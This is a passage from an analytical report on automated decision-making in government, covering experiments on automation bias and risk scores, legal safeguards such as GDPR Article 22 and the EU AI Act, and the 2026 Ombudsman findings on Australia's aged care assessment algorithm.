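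Bad design and pressure for savings together explain why Robodebt was launched, and concealment explains much of why it lasted. As in Colorado, the gap between procedure and purpose opened when the system went live, so "institutional drift" is not an accurate description of Robodebt. The term fits the Dutch affair better, although all-or-nothing recovery was harsh from the first family it affected. Showing that the Dutch gap widened would require knowing what share of checked parents lost a full year's benefit over a minor fault, for each year from 2005. The compensation figures cannot show this, because they count parents who applied for redress many years later and may include thousands who were never victims.

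The distinction affects which safeguards would have helped. The Royal Commission now recommends that every proposal to Cabinet include a plain statement of the law. If Cabinet had received one in March 2015, it could have stopped Robodebt before the first notice went out. In the Netherlands, a similar statement would have described the all-or-nothing rule as lawful, and for most of the affair the highest court would have agreed.

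## 2010 to 2026: experiments on whether automation worsens or prevents drift

The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch affair examined agencies that had already failed, so they could not show how often automation goes wrong or what those agencies would have done without it. Experiments are better at showing what would have happened without a tool, because they compare officials or districts that received it with similar ones that did not. Most of the tools tested this way, such as risk scores and fingerprint readers, date from the 2010s, so the results mostly describe the past and provide little evidence about language models.

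### Whether officials defer to a machine

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before child protection agencies bought risk scores. They distinguish *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on machines, while being accountable to others for the result made them rely on machines less. If officials behave the same way, automation bias would probably increase in an agency that loses accountability.

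The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*. People who have seen a program make a mistake may ignore its advice even when it predicts better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and aversion mostly in forecasting, where any adviser will sometimes be wrong. Public agencies do both kinds of work, such as checking whether a payslip is missing and predicting whether a child will come to harm.

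Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference in a public-sector setting with three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in both the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904.

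The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, following advice when it fits one's stereotypes. It occurred with the expert's advice as well as the algorithm's, so the software did not create the prejudice. But an official who acts on prejudice can cite a score as the reason, and a supervisor reading the file will see only that the official followed the system.

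In the third experiment, run soon after the childcare benefit affair, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may have differed from the general public before the scandal, and nobody had run the experiment on them earlier.

The finding on automation bias covers only whether participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. If 60 of 100 participants followed the algorithm against the evidence, and 60 of another 100 did the same with the expert, the comparison would show no special deference to machines, even though most people in both groups had ignored the evidence. Participants also made a single hypothetical choice, while an official who sees 40 scores a day, most of them correct, has more reason to stop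 checking.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the assumptions behind 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm with research on how people behave. In most of the studies Green cites, people could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several American states overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain people whose scores favored release, and more often when the defendant was black.

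In these studies, automation bias persisted despite the usual remedies of training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Green also thinks that oversight wrongly shifts blame from the managers and suppliers who chose the data, the target and the workload to the front-line official who signs the decision. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

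Much of this evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments, whose participants are often not officials and know only what the screen shows about the case. The studies also tend to count an override as a mistake if it makes the prediction less accurate. This is fair when the task is only to predict, but a judge may release a defendant with a high score because her children would otherwise go into care, and that decision can serve the law even if it lowers measured accuracy. It is harder to defend judges who treated black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

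A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. The tasks varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in a given agency, but the results suggest that it is worth looking for what officials know that the software does not.

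### Call screeners who corrected a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an accidental test. Staff on its child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county will investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the screen marked the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

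The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of counts, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They had data on 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

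Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They did not always follow the label, though. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried it, and only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15 per cent in the second. Staff were therefore finding families with real problems even when the displayed score understated their risk.

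The staff probably did not notice that the score was wrong. They could hear the caller's account and open the same records the model used, which would have led many of them to the right decision whatever the score. They had also learned the job before the agency adopted the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later, who have never had to read the raw records without the tool, would do as well. This may be the most important question the case raises for the study of drift, because the software stays in use as the agency replaces its staff over the years.

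Another reason for caution is that most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The analysis is also retrospective and not randomised, and staff corrected overestimates less clearly, except at the top of the scale. Errors were measured against the model's own repaired score, which is also a prediction and could be wrong about a child. Even so, the analysis covers trained staff making real decisions about real families, as few of the experiments in Green's review do.

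### A trial that used hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, run with one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, discussed every new report and decided unanimously whether to investigate. They could consult the tool's score for a random half of the families, and the screen left it blank for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

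The score estimated the probability that the county would place a child in foster care within two years; a score of 20 meant 48 per cent. Removal is an imperfect proxy for danger because it records what the agency did in the past rather than what the child suffered. A trial that measured success by whether investigations led to more removals could have found success merely because the agency's decisions had become more like its past ones. Grimon and Mills instead used data from outside the agency on hospital visits across the state that doctors associate with abuse and neglect.

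They combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that ordinary care would have prevented, into one index of harm. Children whose teams could see the score had an index 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The children whom the county removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others, a gap about nine times as large. Admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children, though chance could more easily explain this result (p = 0.068).

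Teams investigated more of the children who turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who did not, at every level of the score. Unexpectedly, they did this without investigating more families overall or concentrating on high scores. The model used only the family's history, not the current allegation, and the team could have looked up most of that history anyway. Having the history in a single number seems to have left teams more time to consider what the caller was saying and what had changed at home. The notes of the meetings support this reading, and the gains were largest in complicated cases.

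Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. They conclude that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, and that they investigated Hispanic and low-income families less disproportionately. The experiment did not test this comparison, because letting software alone decide whether to check on a child was neither legal nor practical.

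When the team could not see the scores, low-scoring black children were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. The gap largely closed when the team could see the scores, but the sample contained only 170 black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant result for these differences. The February 2026 version withdraws it because of an error in how the statistical software handled the calculation.

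The main result is promising but uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the harm index runs from almost no effect to about twice the reported effect. Grimon and Mills had registered the index's six components in advance, but not the index itself. They found no significant change in how often families were reported again. The study also belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, so an independent replication would be very useful. An evaluation of a similar tool in another agency overlapped with the pandemic and was too small to detect effects on children.

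### When a model learns the wrong target

Officials can correct a score only if they can tell that it is wrong, which is hard when the model accurately predicts the wrong target. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented such a case in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses and easier access to appointments. The extra care was meant for those with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, because sick people usually cost more and insurers already had the bills.

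Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, distrusts doctors after bad experiences, and costs $10,200. A model that predicts spending will correctly rank the first patient higher, so an auditor who compares its predictions with the next year's bills will find nothing wrong.

This happened systematically by race. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, black patients with a given number of chronic illnesses cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, so they had to be sicker to receive the same score. Among patients above the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the program had selected people by illness, the share of black patients in that group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors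 could add patients to the program and corrected a little of the imbalance, but far less than changing what the score predicted would have.

The researchers then trained new versions of the model on the same data. When the model predicted chronic illnesses instead of total cost, the share of black patients in the highest-risk group rose from about 14 to 27 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to test an index that combined health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new index reduced that difference by 84 per cent.

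This is very clear evidence that a proxy can displace a purpose. The designers had put the proxy into the model, and everyone downstream worked with the result. Unlike in cases where people respond to a measure, no manager was chasing a bonus and nobody falsified a record. But a few people were able to replace the proxy by changing a column of data, whereas a benefits agency may need years of persuasion to get its officials to stop valuing speed.

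The new target is still a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so the count of illnesses will miss part of the need. The 84 per cent figure comes from recalculating old records and does not measure how many patients got better. Because the gap was built in from the start, the study is evidence that the target was badly chosen, but it does not show whether things were getting worse over time.

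### Better bail decisions on paper

Bail decisions in New York are a useful test because their purpose was unusually clear. Shortly after an arrest, judges had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and state law required them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand of these decisions from 2008 to 2013 and tested whether it would have made better ones.

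Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare the model's decisions with the judges'. The study relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges jail 10 of every 100 defendants and strict judges jail 20. The outcomes of the 90 defendants the lenient judges released are known. If the model picks 10 of those 90 to jail as well, the total jailed rises to 20, the same as under the strict judges. The number of the remaining 80 who missed court can then be compared with the number among the 80 the strict judges released.

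"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that a model predicting defendants' risk of missing court could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. The model could have made such gains while also reducing racial disparities in jail. Judges released many defendants whom the model rated as extremely risky while jailing others who posed little risk. Part of the problem was that judges were inconsistent, since a model of their own habits, applied evenly, did better than they did.

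These were simulations, and no court used the model. When real judges received risk scores, the gains were much smaller. Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider the scores. Releases rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research showing that racial differences in Kentucky grew, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

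In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues re-examined a randomised trial from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in about half of nearly 1,900 cases. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, and following it mechanically would have produced worse decisions. This does not refute Kleinberg's result, because the Wisconsin score simply adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, and the trial involved only one judge. But it is a reason not to assume that all algorithms have the same effect.

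### Payments that skipped the middlemen

The strongest evidence that automation can bring a programme closer to its purpose comes from India, where the automation involved very little prediction. India's rural employment scheme entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. In the 2000s local officials could report work that nobody had done and keep the wages. Researchers call such losses *leakage*, and they are an example of the control loss that Tullock and Downs described.

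The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards that stored fingerprints to pay wages under this scheme, as well as pensions. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded it to randomise the order of the rollout across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. Workers in the first group of subdistricts gave a fingerprint to an agent in their own village and received cash. Workers in the comparison group still collected their money the old way, often from a post office.

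After two years, only about half of payments in the first group went through the cards. The researchers compared official payment records with what households said they had received. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that leakage in the employment scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31 per cent. Workers' earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent, while government spending stayed about the same. Workers also spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment and waited fewer days for it.

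These figures directly measure whether the programmes served their purpose, because they count the money that reached the people it was meant for. The researchers also found no fall in access to either programme, although the usual objection to stricter checks is that honest people will lose out. One reason is that the government kept paying people who had no card, which also let some fraud continue. More than 90 per cent of recipients in the first group who had used the cards preferred them.

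The trial added a fingerprint check and changed who handed over the money, and the lottery did not separate the effects of the two. The researchers' further comparisons suggest that village delivery made payment faster and the fingerprint check reduced theft. They also report that the state nearly scrapped the cards, largely because complaints reached its leaders through local officials who had lost income and so had a reason to want the reform to fail. The survey of recipients helped to save the system by giving the government evidence that did not come from those officials.

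Village councils in Bihar used to request money for the employment scheme in advance, and each request went up through two levels of administration. From September 2012, councils in 69 randomly chosen blocks instead entered the workers' names and wages in a database, which released exactly the total of those wages from a central account. Another 126 blocks kept the old procedure. The new procedure removed the intermediate officials' power to delay a request and left a record that an auditor could check.

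In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that spending fell by 24 per cent, yet households reported slightly more work than before. Most of the money saved had therefore probably never reached workers. The database also contained fewer invented households, and the declared personal wealth of the scheme's officials fell by 10 per cent. However, workers had to wait longer for their wages, so the reform set back one of the programme's aims while advancing another.

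The experiment lasted about seven months, but India later extended the same principle to the whole country, and the researchers estimate that this led to a lasting 19 per cent fall in spending. Without random assignment for this part, they relied on differences in when states adopted the change. Even so, it is one of the few results in this field that held up when a trial became ordinary administration.

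### Fingerprints and food rations

The smartcard study left open whether fingerprint checks reduce corruption wherever the state introduces them. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) tested this in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where poor households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. In a trial covering 15 million beneficiaries, a lottery decided which areas would first require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national identity database.

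The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. For households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, it cut the value of the grain they received by 10 per cent. The check probably failed to reduce leakage because shopkeepers had mostly stolen by giving real customers less than their due, and a fingerprint does not verify how much grain a customer receives.

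The state then used the recorded sales to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and reduced the next delivery accordingly. Leakage dropped sharply, but so did the amount that households received, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain elsewhere had less to hand out. The lottery did not cover this second step, so the estimate rests on changes over time and is less certain than the estimate for the first step.

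Whether Jharkhand moved closer to its purpose depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose a reform prevents the theft of 100 rupees of grain but also denies 30 rupees of grain to families entitled to it. A finance ministry will record a 130-rupee fall in spending. If a rupee lost by a hungry family matters four times as much as a rupee stolen, the families' loss counts as 120 rupees, and the reform has done more harm than good. AFDC's error penalties had counted only one of the two kinds of error.

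### Conditions that separate the good results from the bad

In both child protection studies, staff had information that the model lacked, especially what the caller had just said. They also had experience and enough time to use it. Michigan's officials had little besides the computer's flag and an unanswered questionnaire. Oversight seems to work when the reviewer adds information rather than just a signature, which fits the meta-analysis. Any agency that promises human review could therefore be asked what the reviewer will look at besides the output.

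The effect of automation also depends on the kind of task. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) extends the debate over curtailment and enablement to AI. Goldsmith and Yang expect AI to curtail judgement in routine work and support it in complex cases. They ran no experiment, but the Colorado trial's results are consistent with their view of complex cases. Routine work can still be unsafe to automate, as it was in Robodebt.

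The Indian trials suggest that how well a check works depends on how the money goes missing. Fingerprint checks helped stop payments to invented workers but did almost nothing to stop people being given less than they were owed. The trials also show the value of having an alternative to the automated check. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no cards, while Jharkhand's stricter rule denied food to people whose paperwork was incomplete. Indiana's counties had offered a similar alternative while caseworkers could still sort out missing documents.

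In the studies with good results, someone also compared the agency's records with a source the agency did not control. Grimon and Mills used hospital data, and the researchers in India asked households. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the spending model only because they could compare the bills with medical records. An agency that evaluates its software against its own decisions, as it might be tempted to do with a model trained on past removals, may learn only that its decisions are consistent.

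These conditions come from comparing a few studies in different countries, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Agencies that agree to a lottery, or admit to a glitch as Allegheny County did, are probably better run than most, so the same tools may do worse elsewhere.

### Why a trial can miss drift

| Study | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | One sitting | Choices in an invented case |
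| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 17 months after launch | Agreement with a corrected score, services provided |
| Grimon and Mills | 17 months | Hospital visits |
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Past records | Illness at a given score |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Past records | Missed court dates, simulated |
| Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh | 2 years | Money received by households |
| Fund flows in Bihar | 7 months, then national data | Spending, work done, officials' wealth |

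Institutional drift is gradual, and most of these studies ended before it would have become visible. Staff take time to lose the habit of reading a file, and people who steal from a system or game it take time to find its weak points. Grimon and Mills did split their trial into quarters. The effect was steady for the first three and absent in the last, probably because too little time remained to observe hospital visits. This is reassuring about the first year, but the trial was too short to show whether the effect would last a decade.

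A more basic limit is that comparing two groups in a trial cannot reveal a decline that affects both equally. Imagine that a trial in the invented benefit office gives a new tool to the officials handling half the applicants. In the first year, officials wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 applicants without the tool and 5 with it. Then the ministry tightens its target, experienced staff leave, and two years later the figures are 18 and 15. The trial still counts as a success because the tool still prevents 3 wrongful refusals per 100, even though the office as a whole has become far worse.

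If the tool helped cause the decline, the trial may miss that too. A manager who sees good results may cut staff throughout the office, including those who handle files without the tool. Randomising whole districts, as the Indian studies did, detects more of these effects than randomising families. But it cannot detect a change that begins above the district level, such as a legislature that stops asking questions because the software was evaluated well.

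The longer studies of Kentucky's judges and India's national reform have several years of data but no random assignment, so their comparisons are weaker. Indiana's longer study relied on a natural experiment that nobody planned. An agency could produce long-run evidence deliberately by having experienced officials fully review a small random sample of cases every year, using the same questions each time. The wrongful refusals in that sample would show whether the gap between the agency's purpose and its conduct was growing, whichever software it used.

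## 2016 to 2026: legal safeguards and Australia's aged care assessment tool

Call screeners in Allegheny County could correct a faulty risk score because they heard the caller and were free to override the score. Laws on automated decisions seldom require both conditions. Under many, the only question is whether a human took part, and some require only that an agency fill in a form or publish a notice. In November 2025, Australia began letting software set the funding for older people's care at home. An assessor conducts the interview but cannot change the result, which makes the scheme a good test of what such laws would cover.

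### A right that depends on one word

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and has applied it since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Public agencies mostly rely on the third exception. A government can let software decide benefit claims by passing a law that allows it, provided the law also protects the rights of the people concerned.

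Suppose one agency lets software refuse 1,000 claims, while another has an official confirm the same refusals at 20 seconds each, which takes under six hours in total. Article 22 covers applicants at the first agency, but the second agency can argue that it doesn't cover theirs.

European courts have made that argument harder to win. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its platform was little more than symbolic. In December the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A risk score that benefit officials nearly always follow could count too, which would make Article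 22 broader than Busuioc thought in 2020. But someone has to sue first and show how officials used the score. Most of what is known about compliance comes from such disputes, so little is known about agencies that nobody has challenged.

Britain kept the European rule when it left the Union, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, when this change took effect, organisations can generally leave significant decisions to software, with stricter conditions if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. These safeguards apply only to decisions made without *meaningful* human involvement.

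The word "meaningful" rules out a pure rubber stamp, but it does not specify how much time, information or authority an official needs. An agency can also remove a decision from the safeguards by adding a reviewer, even one who catches few errors. Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of the fraud findings that the state later reversed. If a court had considered their involvement meaningful, a British-style law's safeguards for automated decisions would not have covered the people accused in those cases, though they could still have appealed through the ordinary routes.

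### Canada's questionnaire and the public registers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and federal departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers software that assists an official as well as software that decides, so it avoids the dispute over "solely". Before launching a system, a department completes an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Software can make the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must make it at levels III and IV. Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review and explanation.

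Level III starts just above 50 per cent of the maximum score. If a department reports enough precautions, such as consulting the public and testing its data, the questionnaire reduces the score by 15 per cent. A system that scores 56 per cent therefore drops below 50, into level II, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The precautions may well be worthwhile, but the department is assessing itself and saves money if its system is placed at the lower level.

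In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues published a register of 303 automated tools in government. Federal departments had by then published fewer than 20 impact assessments. The directive did not cover all of these tools, since some were older and others made no decisions about anyone, so the gap does not show how often departments broke it. Even so, a Canadian looking for the assessment of a particular tool would probably not have found one.

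Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government started a national one in 2022. A typical entry describes what a tool is for, what data it uses and whom to contact. Britain has a similar standard, which became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January.

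The Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies and found that four disclosed their use of automated decisions. Readers cannot tell which of the other 19 don't automate decisions and which do but failed to disclose it. A register would be more useful if agencies with nothing to enter had to say so. Even a complete register would not by itself make an agency accountable in Bovens's sense.

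### European duties that have yet to apply

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more than disclosure. It classes several government uses of AI as *high-risk*, including deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

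CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer organisation, sets out criticisms of these rights assessments: they cover only some high-risk systems, the public may not see them, and the act does not prescribe how experts and affected people should contribute. CECU fears that agencies will treat the assessment as a formality. That would be goal displacement, which the assessment is meant to prevent.

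The final act kept a public database of high-risk systems, which the European Ombudsman had listed among the transparency measures in the original proposal, but the public cannot see entries on policing and migration. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, so there is no record of compliance to examine yet. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

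The act may miss the kind of software that has caused much of the harm so far. It defines AI by a system's capacity to infer from data how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt averaged incomes with a fixed formula, so a government could probably run the same scheme in Europe without triggering the high-risk duties, though other laws would still apply. The limit is understandable because the duties would otherwise cover a great many ordinary spreadsheets, but a false debt is just as harmful to the person who receives it when a programmer wrote the rule.

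### A South African grant and a monthly bank check

A court can strike down an automated check without a special law on algorithms. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic, pays 370 rand a month to adults with almost no income. People apply online, and the social security agency compares their details with government databases and bank records. An applicant whose account receives more than 624 rand in a month can lose that month's grant. If a cousin sends her 700 rand for a funeral, the bank record of the deposit is accurate but doesn't show that she has an income.

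The Institute for Economic Justice (a research group) and the campaign #PayTheGrants sued the government, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. The court objected to making people apply online, to the broad definition of income, and to how the agency relied on database and bank checks. It also objected to a rule against submitting new evidence on appeal. Under that rule, the woman could not use a letter from her cousin to explain the deposit, so the person deciding her appeal would have the same data as the software.

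The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends a judgment, so the checks did not change immediately, even though people who had been refused a grant had won in court.

### From an interview to one of eight sums

Australia's Support at Home programme is meant to help more older people stay in their homes instead of moving into residential care. It started on 1 November 2025 as part of wider reforms to aged care. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* and Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describe how the process works:

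1. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs.
2. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year.
3. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.
4. The assessor helps to draw up a support plan and approves some services, within the limits that the algorithms have set.

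Placing a person one level too high or too low changes their funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A person given the right level but the wrong priority can wait many months for funding, even though nobody disputes that they need it.

ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from Australia's national audit office, describes the software as rules-based. This suggests that it was not trained on past cases, but someone still had to decide how much each answer should count. The Hindustan Times article compares two ways of setting these weights. The better way is to assess many people, record the care they receive, and check which amounts of care produce good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, it used experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need. These estimates are a reasonable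 starting point, but experts can disagree, and a system can be built on their estimates without testing whether it predicts how people fare.

The questionnaire combines 11 existing tools that researchers had validated separately, each with its own error rate. If each tool independently misjudged 3 per cent of people, the chance that at least one was wrong about a given person would be 28 per cent (1 − 0.97¹¹). Not every such error would change the funding level, and some would cancel out. But validating each tool separately does not show that the final level is right.

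### Why assessors lost the override

The government removed assessors' power to override the result because it wanted thousands of people to receive consistent decisions. This was a serious argument, as it was when Arkansas complained that its nurses were inconsistent. An assessor visiting someone at home may also find it easier to raise their level than to lower it. The department has said that funding is limited, so if assessors mostly raised levels, other people might have to wait longer.

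Consistency is a proxy for fairness. Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Assessors put 60 of them at level 5, 20 at level 4 and 20 at level 6, while the algorithm puts all 100 at level 4. The algorithm is perfectly consistent but wrong about everyone, while the assessors are right about 60 people. The department can check consistency by running the same answers twice. Checking accuracy is much more expensive because the department would have to find out what each person needs.

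The decision to remove the override went against expert advice, according to Hindustan Times. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection concerns the role the department gave the tool more than the questions in it. A questionnaire with rough scoring can still help an assessor remember to ask about falls or memory loss, but the rough scoring becomes a reason to distrust it once the score is final.

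Aged Care Guide reports evidence to a Senate committee that officials had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The department was clearly aware of the override issue before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes an email marked as highly important, with the subject "Dot points on override", sent on 14 October 2025, 18 days before the programme started.

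### Eight hundred requests for a review

People who think their level is wrong can ask for a review. About 800 had done so when Hindustan Times described the system, which the federal Ombudsman was still investigating. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 failed because they had no legal standing.

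Reviewers changed 132 decisions, which is 59 per cent of the 224 on which they reached a view but only 24 per cent of all 541 they were asked to review. The first figure is alarming, but it cannot be applied to everyone the tool has assessed, because people with good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review. The totals also do not distinguish errors made by assessors in entering answers from errors made by the algorithm in scoring correct answers.

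The small number of requests is also hard to interpret. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, under an earlier version of the rules. If it has done about as many since, 800 requests would be 0.4 per cent of assessments. The figure could be low because people are satisfied or because they are confused. According to Hindustan Times, applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their level, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful. Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and help rose by 50 per cent over three months.

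Politicians took up the complaints quickly. On 9 February 2026, the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Later that month, members from outside the main parties wrote to Rae about the assessment system and other problems, and asked when he would respond to an earlier Senate report (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026). By April, assessors were complaining that the tool "handcuffs" their judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's coverage page, *Integrated Assessment Tool*.

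In June the government gave people with motor neurone disease priority access to aged care. The change was sensible because the illness progresses fast and a long wait can be disastrous. It also follows the pattern Crozier described, in which an organisation responds to a failed rule by adding another. People with less well-known illnesses that progress just as fast still depend on the general rules, which may not give them priority.

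### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it and called for human oversight and accessible reviews (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, makes ten recommendations.

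Anderson's main conclusion was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. According to Orange City Life, Anderson wrote that the department had failed to grasp important parts of its own legal rules and might not grasp them even now.

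The department had said that it tested the tool thoroughly, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. But the Senate heard evidence that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The two claims can be reconciled, because Anderson found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, not the system that now decides people's funding. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report by The Guardian, adds that the government's public statements gave the impression that this testing covered the current model.

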